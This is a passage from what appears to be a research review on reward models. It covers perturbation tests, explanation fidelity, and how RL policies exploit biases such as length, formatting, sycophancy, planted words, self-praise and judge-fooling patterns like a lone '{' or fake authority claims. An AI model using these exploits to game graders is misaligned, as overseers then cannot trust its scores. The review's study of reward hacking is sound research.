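For the policy experiment, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low risk on the chat pairs and five with high risk. They used each one to train two policies with PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. One policy trained on clean prompts, and the other on a mix that included perturbed prompts, with instructions that led it to respond in the perturbed styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 test prompts, ignoring style, format and language.

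Zang and colleagues conclude that a reward model's risk score predicts the win rate of its perturbed policy far better than its change in accuracy under perturbation does. The Spearman correlation with win rate was −0.881 for risk and −0.261 (p = 0.467) for the change in accuracy.

However, the win rate compares two policies trained with the same reward model, so it measures how much perturbations during training hurt the policy, not how good the policy is. Suppose one reward model produces a policy of quality 80 with clean data in training and 70 with perturbed data, while another produces a policy of quality 50 with both. The second reward model would have the higher win rate, but the first would produce the better policy in either setting. The experiment only supports the claim that reward models that do badly on perturbed pairs also produce policies that suffer more from perturbed training.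 This is useful for developers whose prompts contain typos and links, but it doesn't tell them which reward model will produce the best policy.

The perturbations were in the training data, and the paper's description of the evaluation doesn't mention perturbing the 100 test prompts, so the effect may also occur on ordinary prompts. But with 100 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

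The selection of reward models also favours the risk score. Choosing five from each end of the risk scale leaves out the middle, where the ranking is hardest to get right. If every policy in the low-risk group did better than every policy in the high-risk group, but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average −0.76. A correlation of −0.88 is very unlikely to be due to chance alone, but much of it could come from the contrast between the two groups. The accuracy change had no such advantage, because the ten reward models were not chosen for very large or very small accuracy changes.

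Its correlation of −0.261 is also very uncertain. With ten reward models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.44, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction. The risk score's interval overlaps this one, running from about −0.97 to −0.56, and doesn't account for the effect of selecting the extremes.

The two groups may also differ in model size. The four reward models with no significant drops on chat have between 13 and 34 billion parameters, while the five with the most significant drops all have 7 or 8 billion. If the ten reward models in the policy experiment came from the ends of this ranking, larger reward models might simply have handled the perturbed training better.

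A more basic gap is that Zang and colleagues compare the risk score with the change in accuracy, not with accuracy itself. A developer choosing a reward model from a leaderboard sees accuracy on clean pairs, and the paper doesn't report how well that predicts the win rate. Some indirect evidence suggests that the risk score doesn't simply measure accuracy. Thirteen of the 26 reward models also appear in RM-Bench's top 20, and for these the rank correlation between chat accuracy and the number of significant drops is only about −0.1. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although it might still predict policy quality better than the risk score does.

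### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The highest published correlation with policy quality comes from a test that doesn't perturb anything. *R-Align* checks whether generative reward models, which explain their verdicts in writing, give sound explanations. In one example, a user's presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but its written explanation is that the sympathetic answer uses a bulleted list.

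For each labelled pair, Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation and then checks whether the reward model's explanation identifies the same decisive differences. The fidelity score is the share of pairs in which both the verdict and the explanation are right. RRM-32B, a reward model trained to reason about its verdicts, was correct on 74.7% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. But 59.0% of those correct verdicts had unsound explanations, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, was almost as accurate, at 74.1%, but had a fidelity score of 44.5%.

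The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each reward model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of maths, coding and chat, while the other continued to improve. Across all the reward models in the study, the average test result had a Pearson correlation of 0.366 with accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with the fidelity score.

The paper doesn't state how many reward models these figures cover, but they are consistent with the six in its results table plus RRM-32B, if RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8. The other six policies averaged between 57.6 and 61.7. With only seven points, one low result can strongly affect the correlations, so they are worth recomputing without RRM-32B.

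The six remaining reward models also allow a calculation that the other studies lack, namely the correlation between fidelity and policy quality with accuracy held fixed. If q is policy quality, f the fidelity score and a the accuracy, this partial correlation is

( r(q,f) − r(q,a) · r(f,a) ) / √( (1 − r(q,a)²) · (1 − r(f,a)²) )

where r is now the ordinary correlation between two quantities.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B and with accuracy held fixed |
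| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Leaving out one reward model, RRM-32B, raises the correlation between accuracy and policy quality on HelpSteer3 from 0.37 to 0.81, so most of the gap between accuracy and the fidelity score depends on that model. It should still count, because a better test should detect reward models that look as good as their rivals but ruin the policy. The fidelity score did detect RRM-32B, but that is only one case.

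Among the other six reward models, fidelity still seems to help predict policy quality beyond what accuracy does. With so few models, though, a partial correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and two of the three barely do. On HelpSteer3, accuracy also adds to what fidelity predicts, since its partial correlation with policy quality is 0.88 when fidelity is held fixed.

Two of the six reward models were also the paper's own, trained to give explanations that match Gemini's. They had the highest fidelity scores and produced the two best policies. This shows that the training method works, but it makes the correlation less informative about other reward models. Matching Gemini's explanations may simply reflect general ability, which would help a reward model in many ways.

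A reward model's verdict can be stable even when its explanation is unsound, because a language model's written explanation need not describe what caused its verdict. The reward model that praised the bulleted list might still prefer the sympathetic answer without the bullets, and removing them would test this directly. Checking explanations and perturbing answers would probably catch some of the same reward models, but *R-Align* doesn't compare the two tests, and reward models that output only a number can't be given a fidelity score.

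### How many reward models would be enough?

All these studies use too few reward models to compare two predictors with much confidence. The table shows the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.6.

| Number of reward models | Example | Smallest significant correlation | Interval around 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
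| 4 | Liu and colleagues | 0.95 | −0.85 to 0.99 |
| 7 | *R-Align* | 0.75 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 10 | Zang and colleagues | 0.63 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 13 | Shang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.07 to 0.87 |
| 55 | None of these | 0.27 | 0.40 to 0.75 |

These figures hold only if the reward models are independent, which they rarely are. Many of the 26 that Zang and colleagues audited come from the same Llama 3 models, and several are versions of one another. If related reward models share weaknesses, ten of them may provide no more information than five or six unrelated ones.

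Showing that one predictor is better than another takes more data than showing that it works at all. If the true correlation with policy quality is 0.4 for accuracy and 0.7 for a perturbation score, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.5, a study would need about 55 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each reward model would need at least one policy training run, and preferably several, because random variation between runs weakens both correlations with policy quality.

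Choosing the metric after seeing the results makes the problem worse. Ten perturbations on five parts of RM-Bench give 50 effect sizes for every reward model. If all 50 were independent and unrelated to policy quality, there would still be a 92% chance that at least one correlated significantly with it. Zang and colleagues used the overall risk on chat rather than searching for the best of the 50. But a developer who picked the most predictive perturbation from such an audit would probably choose one that fails on the next set of reward models. Fixing the metric in advance, or testing it on reward models not used to choose it, would avoid this.

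A large study would also need to report the partial correlation between consistency and policy quality with accuracy held fixed, because the value of measuring consistency depends on how closely it tracks accuracy. Suppose consistency correlates with policy quality at 0.6 and accuracy does so at 0.7. If consistency and accuracy correlate with each other at 0.8, the partial correlation is only 0.09, and a developer who knows the accuracy learns almost nothing from the perturbation test. The partial correlation rises to 0.66 if consistency and accuracy correlate at 0.2.

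Such a study would take fairly little compute for best-of-n, because no policy needs training. Malik and colleagues have already scored 113 reward models on both accuracy and best-of-16, so running a set of perturbations on the same models would be enough to calculate the partial correlation. However, the result might not hold for reinforcement learning, where a better predictor would be more useful.

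## Do policies pick up the features their reward model over-weights?

Even a large study of that kind would relate perturbation scores only to overall policy quality, not to whether policies exploit the particular features that their reward model over-weights. Researchers can partly test this by measuring a feature's effect on the reward and counting how often it appears in the policy's answers before and after training. Ideally, they also train a policy with a second reward model that lacks the bias but is otherwise the same. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell why a feature became more common.

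### Why a rise in the feature isn't enough

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how RLHF changes any feature of a policy's answers. Suppose that a share p of the starting policy's answers to a prompt contain a list. At the theoretical optimum of RLHF, this share changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's answers with a list, m₀ is the same average over its answers without one, and Z is the average over all its answers. Lists become more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Best-of-n follows a similar rule, with a power of the answer's reward quantile in place of e^(r/β).

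The change therefore depends on how well answers with lists score overall, not just on what the list itself adds. Take β = 0.5 and a policy that uses lists in 30% of its answers. The table shows the share after training with an unbiased reward model and with one that gives every list an undeserved 0.5 points:

| Answers with lists are otherwise | Lists after training, no bias | Lists after training, with bias |
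| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally good | 30% | 54% |
| 0.5 points better | 54% | 76% |
| 0.8 points worse | 8% | 19% |

In the middle row, lists become more common even with the unbiased reward model, because the answers that contain them are better. In the last row, lists become rarer despite the bias. Counting lists before and after training would therefore mislead in both cases. Comparing the two policies would show the bias, because the policy trained with the biased reward model always produces more lists than the one trained with the unbiased model.

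The direction can also depend on the strength of the optimization. Only the average rewards matter when β is large, but when β is small, a few answers with extremely high rewards can dominate m₁, so a feature that scores badly on average may still spread. Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They report that the difference in reward between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

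### How much of the reward gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length, the best-known feature that reward models over-weight. They trained LLaMA 7B policies with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (open-ended questions with human labels), Stack (technical questions labelled by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted answers into 20-token length buckets and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket.

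| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before PPO, tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reward gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because PPO more than doubled the length of the answers, so few buckets contained many answers from both policies. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, the answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

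This doesn't prove that the reward models over-weighted length, because longer answers may also contain more information. Singhal and colleagues got better evidence by balancing the WebGPT training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often. The correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The ordinary reward model seems to have learned little besides length, though the balanced one probably also had fewer training pairs.

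They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Language models acting as judges compared the resulting policies with the starting ones. The length-only policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, against 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained with the learned reward models.

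Any preference the judges had for long answers can't fully explain the length-only policy's success. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the ordinary PPO policy's, yet it won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers. If so, rewarding a superficial feature can lead to real improvements, and a policy that picks up the feature isn't necessarily worse.

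They also tried to stop PPO from lengthening answers, for example by penalising length, leaving long answers out of the updates or raising the KL penalty. When training still worked, the answers were often shorter than with ordinary PPO but always longer than the starting policy's.

### From a few hundred biased pairs to a policy

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came closer to the ideal comparison by using reward models whose training data differed by only about 1% to 2%. They removed all the UltraFeedback pairs that contained bold text or lists and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. To train the biased models, they added pairs in which the preferred answer had bold text or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without that formatting.

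Each reward model was tested on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in format. An unbiased model should score the formatted answer higher about half the time.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is about 500 pairs at most. Adding so few pairs would hardly change accuracy on ordinary test data. RewardBench would also reveal little, because only 1.4% of its Chat pairs have bold text only in the preferred answer, and its other sections have even fewer.

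Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with DPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the baseline reward model and three biased ones, which favored bold text, lists or both. For each prompt, the reward model scored five answers from the starting policy, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a training pair. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's data led the policy to use more bold text, and adding both bold and list pairs led it to use more of both formats than the baseline policy did. Since the reward models were otherwise nearly identical, this is good evidence that the policies picked up the planted biases.

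However, the policy trained with the baseline reward model also used more bold text and more lists than the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted answers from the training data doesn't fully remove the bias. That may be true of bold text, but the baseline reward model preferred it in only 57.5% of 200 pairs, about two standard errors above chance. Remaining bias is a poor explanation for the lists, since the reward model preferred them only 51% of the time. More likely, the answers with lists scored higher for some other reason, such as being more complete, as in the middle row of the earlier table. If so, the policy picked up a feature that its reward model does not over-weight.

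Online training made the formats even more common. Another experiment started from a policy with much less formatting and used the reward model biased toward both formats. One policy was trained on 60,000 prompts in a single round of DPO. Another was trained in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with the reward model scoring new answers from the updated policy each round. After one round, the second policy used the formats about as much as the first did after all its training, and by the end it used them considerably more. PPO also led to more formatting than the single round of DPO. These results are consistent with RM-Bench, where reward models less affected by style tended to produce policies whose scores depended less on style.

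Many public reward models have format biases at least as large as the planted ones. On pairs that differed only in bold text, ArmoRM preferred the bold version 98% of the time. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward in the experiments by Shang and colleagues and in the experiments on reward variance, so a policy could have scored better there just by using more bold text. Biases can also be negative. FsfairX, another public reward model, preferred the version with an emoji only 15% of the time, so we expect a policy trained with it to use fewer emojis.

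### Do people want these features too?

A reward model over-weights a feature only if it values the feature more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this difference for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite those versions to remove it. They compared the two rewrites because side effects of rewriting, such as smoother wording, should affect both. Three people judged each pair.

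The study tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three proprietary language models as judges. On average across the five features, exaggerating a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model choosing the response and −0.12 with people choosing it, so the reward models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

Individual features differed widely from these averages. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. The reward models strongly preferred lists, and people chose the list version about as often. If a policy trained with one of these reward models began to use more lists, it would be following a preference that people share, at least when they compare two answers side by side.

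Disagreement alone doesn't show that a policy has something to exploit. If people and a reward model each preferred the flattering answer in half of the pairs, but not the same half, they could disagree on 50% of pairs even though the reward model favored flattery no more than people did. Something like this happened with sycophancy: the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs but chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The language models used as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A policy would therefore gain more from flattery if one of these judges supplied the reward.

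Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases to the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators preferred the answer with the list 65.5% of the time. They preferred answers with jargon 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have exaggerated this slight preference. Fine-tuning the reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature cut the average difference between their preference rates and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not over-weighted before fine-tuning.

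They didn't train a policy, so their results predict which features a policy might pick up but don't test that prediction. Their only check on general usefulness was RewardBench, where scores hardly changed. To test the prediction, one could train policies with each reward model from before and after the fine-tuning, then count all five features in the policies' answers.

### Planting a bias in the judge

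In natural reward models, a bias is hard to separate from other biases and from real quality, but researchers can avoid this problem by adding a bias of known size. *RRM* (2024), whose training method Srivastava and colleagues used as a baseline, added bold text and emojis to some of the preferred answers in its training data. The researchers then inserted the emoji into 5% to 50% of a policy's answers and had reward models pick the best of n. The ordinary reward model picked answers with the emoji more often than the one trained to be robust. This shows that selection favours a planted feature when it is already present, but not that a policy would learn to produce it.

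Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a form of sycophancy in their preference pairs. The preferred answer began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs, and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. A Bradley-Terry reward model that could learn only the effect of this phrase would add log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points, to answers that began with it. But the user's suggested answer was correct in every prompt, so a policy could learn to say the phrase without learning to endorse false claims.

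The closest to a causal test is Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model grades each answer against a written list of criteria, and the grade is the reward. They used

reward = clean score + α · b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary judge and b is 1 if a separate judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, the feature is worth as much as half of the range of the clean score. The policy was Qwen3-4B, which they trained with GRPO on instruction following (VerInstruct) and on medical questions (HealthBench). Both judges were larger Qwen models.

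They planted one of four preferences in each run, either for particular words, a kind or reassuring tone, praise of the answer itself, or a rigid structure. On VerInstruct, for example, the word preference rewarded "empower" and the structure preference rewarded answers divided into three parts. The onset of hacking is the step where the reward has clearly separated from the clean score and the feature is common among high-scoring answers. The last column gives results on a test of the trained skill, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for the medical questions.

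| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset, step | Test score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | – |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
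| HealthBench | Structure | No hacking | – |

The policy picked up the planted feature in six of the eight runs, and in all six it scored lower on the test than the policy trained without a bonus. In all three VerInstruct runs with hacking, it also scored below the untrained policy, which scored 31.7 on IFBench. In the HealthBench runs, it scored below the untrained policy's 42.8 only when the planted feature was self-praise.

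Some published evidence overstates how far the features spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues measure how common a feature is among answers with a reward of at least 0.99, but the bonus for having the feature helps answers reach that reward. The difference between the reward and the clean score avoids this problem because it is averaged over all answers and equals α times the share with the feature. Their definition of onset also requires this difference to reach between 0.08 and 0.12, which means that between 16% and 24% of all answers had the feature.

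After onset, the feature usually spread fast. In five of the six runs, its incidence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The paper doesn't say whether this means percentage points. In the run that rewarded particular words on HealthBench, the share of high-scoring answers with the feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

The exception was structure, which spread slowly on VerInstruct. Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the format being hard for a small model. When they asked the policy model, Qwen3-4B, directly for each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of 300 trials, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features.

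The bonus may not be the main reason structure spread on VerInstruct, because a larger bonus barely sped it up. Structure reached 20% of high-scoring answers at step 171 with α = 0.3, step 171 with α = 0.5 and step 169 with α = 1, and it reached 30% at step 311 or 312 in every case. For words on HealthBench, a larger bonus did speed up the spread, as we would expect if the bonus drove it. There, the feature reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80 respectively. Structure may have spread mainly for another reason, perhaps because the clean judge also gave higher scores to well-organised answers. Counting the structure in the answers of the policy trained without a bonus would test this.

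The two runs without hacking show that a policy can fail to exploit even a large bias, at least in runs of this length. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that kind closing remarks in instruction-following tasks and rigid structures in medical answers were too rare for the policy to learn that they earned extra reward.

Self-praise may instead have started late because it was at first more common in answers that didn't do the task well. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the odds of self-praise in answers that did the task well were only a little over half the odds in those that didn't. This resembles the last row of the earlier table, where a feature that occurs mostly in worse answers can become rarer despite a bonus.

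These experiments show clearly that optimization alone can lead a policy to a bias in its reward. They probably overstate how often this happens in practice. The bonus was worth half of the quality scale and applied to every prompt, which makes it larger and more regular than many real biases. However, the policy still picked up the feature in the two settings that used a smaller bonus of 0.3. Another limitation is that the clean score comes from a language model with its own biases. In a check of 24 training steps, the clean score differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

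### An accidental bias in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar process in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Use later rose further, mostly among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere.

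OpenAI compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to measure playfulness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A perturbation test would have done so by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the answer again.

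The habit also spread to prompts where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own outputs reinforced the habit, and it found many examples with these words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. Testing the reward model only on Nerdy prompts would have revealed the bias without showing that the habit would spread to other prompts.

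People found this case because they noticed the goblins, so it doesn't indicate how many other over-weighted words never spread. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) doesn't answer that question either, because its language model learned from documents about the reward model biases it exploits. The study shows that a model can act on a description of the biases, but it doesn't show that optimization would find them.

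### How often does the claim hold?

Policies picked up the planted bias in six of eight runs, which is the best available estimate of how often this happens. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 97%, and all eight used the same small policy and a large bonus. No comparable figure exists for natural reward models. Length and formatting usually increase in the studies that measure them, but researchers chose to study these features partly because they had already seen them increase.

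Policies don't pick up exactly the features that their reward model over-weights. Two of the planted biases had no visible effect on the policy. But lists became more common with a reward model that hardly preferred them, and goblins appeared in answers to prompts where the reward that favoured them didn't apply. A signed perturbation effect is therefore better evidence of which way a policy will be pushed than of how far it will move.

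Researchers could measure this for natural reward models by estimating the signed effects of perhaps 30 features on one reward model's scores, training a policy with that model, and correlating the effects with the changes in the policy's answers. They would need to choose the features before seeing the policy. They would also need to repeat the experiment with several reward models, because the features of a single policy's answers don't change independently. An answer with more lists, for example, will often be longer and contain more bold text.

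## Which of a reward model's weaknesses will a policy exploit first?

Two of the eight planted biases had no visible effect on the policy, perhaps because it rarely wrote answers with the favoured feature. Training reinforces only what the policy writes, so testing the reward model alone can't reveal which biases will affect the policy. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined how often a policy produces a flaw with how often the judge rewards it, and tested whether the result could predict, before training, which flaw the policy would exploit first.

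### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues studied language models that judge answers to maths problems by comparing them with a reference answer. The judge either accepts the policy's answer (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). Some judges accept text that contains no answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) supplied 13 of the 14 patterns of this kind in Lyu and colleagues' study, and found that all the generative judges it tested were highly vulnerable to such patterns. But a policy trained with a vulnerable judge did not always exploit it.

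A pattern's propensity is the share of the starting policy's responses that consist of it. Its false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. If each training step uses N responses, then

exposure = N × propensity × false-positive rate

This is the number of rewarded responses of that kind to expect per step at the start of training.

One run used 256 responses per step. In 2.13% of responses, or about 5.5 per step, the starting policy claimed authority instead of solving the problem, as in "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The judge accepted these responses 61% of the time, so the exposure was 3.3 accepted responses per step. In 0.59% of responses, or 1.5 per step, the policy claimed that unnamed theorems proved its answer. The judge accepted these 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the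 first pattern from step 60 onward and never exploited the second, although the second would have looked more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

Accepting a lone "{" is closer to a lack of sensitivity than to a paraphrase failure, because the verdict should change when a bracket replaces the answer. An invariance test would miss this flaw, since no rewording of a correct answer would produce a lone "{". The study therefore bears on consistency partly by analogy. The false-positive rate corresponds to the signed score change in a perturbation test, and propensity corresponds to the policy's own variation in the Gaussian example of cheerfulness.

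### Fourteen patterns at three doses

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns by itself. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fitted any of them, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts them all. Lyu and colleagues therefore built three starting policies by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. Each judge's false-positive rates stayed the same across the three policies.

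They measured the false-positive rates of seven judges on 471 problems. To measure propensity, they sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on each problem set, about 5% as many as one training run uses. They recorded the exposures before training.

The policies then trained with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. There were 36 main runs:

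- 24 runs combined four judges, three starting policies, and either hard or easy problems.
- Nine runs used the other three judges, on hard problems only.
- Three control runs started from a policy without planted patterns.

The untrained policy solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. Every ten steps, the researchers checked 200 answers. They counted a pattern as exploited if, in two checks in a row, the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start.

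### What the policies exploited

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. The table shows how often each score ranked the first exploited pattern highest. It also shows each score's AUROC for the 24 runs with the first four judges. AUROC is the probability that a random exploited pattern scores higher than a random unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | Ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC |
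| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy, with low accuracy as the warning sign | can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the policy first exploited a pattern that had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The judge's accuracy can't predict which pattern will be exploited first, because it is the same for all 14 patterns in a run. Its AUROC was below 0.5, so exploitation was, if anything, more common in runs where the judge was more accurate.

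The false-positive rate alone has an AUROC close to that of exposure because many patterns are easy to rule out. The judge xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policies exploited nothing in its runs. Testing the judge is therefore nearly enough to tell which patterns could be dangerous. Propensity matters more for predicting which of several dangerous patterns a policy will exploit first.

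A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned for checking answers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the policy's own answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of problems on which it accepted "{" from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

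The 12 runs provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would, because they came from only three starting policies. The direct test of whether a larger dose makes exploitation more likely also fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at each dose, the policies exploited none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%.

### Ten runs with predictions recorded beforehand

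Lyu and colleagues then ran a more direct test. They planted only two patterns in each starting policy, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total, and chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. They trained two policies for each of three settings. The table shows the first run of each:

| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
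| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| 1 | Claim of proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| 2 | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| 3 | Claim of proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone would have predicted the order correctly in two of them, and propensity alone in four. The higher exposure was at least twice the lower one in every run, so these were fairly clear cases. The researchers had planned to test another pair with a smaller difference, but dropped it because uncertainty in the measured propensities could have reversed the prediction. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether exposure can predict the order when two patterns have nearly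 equal exposure.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones with an added rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of the four, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the earlier run, another pattern replaced it after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

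Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. In the main runs, the starting step was roughly 280 divided by exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a fixed number of rewards before it spreads. All nine correctly predicted patterns appeared within their 90% windows, but the windows were wide. For the first run in the table, the predicted step was 82, with a window from 44 to 153. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation started early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, because the pattern spread faster than it had in the main runs.

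### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Policies never exploited patterns on easy problems, even those with exposures as high as 9.4. On hard problems in the main runs, they exploited patterns with exposures as low as 1.92. The difference seems to come from how GRPO compares responses within a group.

If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses to a prompt, each accepted response gets the advantage

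√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

An exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only accepted response in its group of eight, 0.72 if the judge accepts five, and 0 if it accepts all eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems.

Rejected exploits matter too, because they get a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability F, the average advantage of writing it is proportional to

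(F − q) / √( q(1 − q) )

With F = 0.61, this is about +1.0 at q = 0.20 and −0.06 at q = 0.64. Exploiting the same flaw therefore helps the policy on hard problems and slightly hurts it on easy ones, where an ordinary answer is more likely to be accepted.

Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gives a score much like the growth rate π(y) · (r(y) − average reward) in the theory of Shang and colleagues. Using this score raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly because it gave lower scores to the patterns that the policies ignored on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues treat this as a secondary analysis, but the score fits the data better than exposure does and has no fitted parameters.

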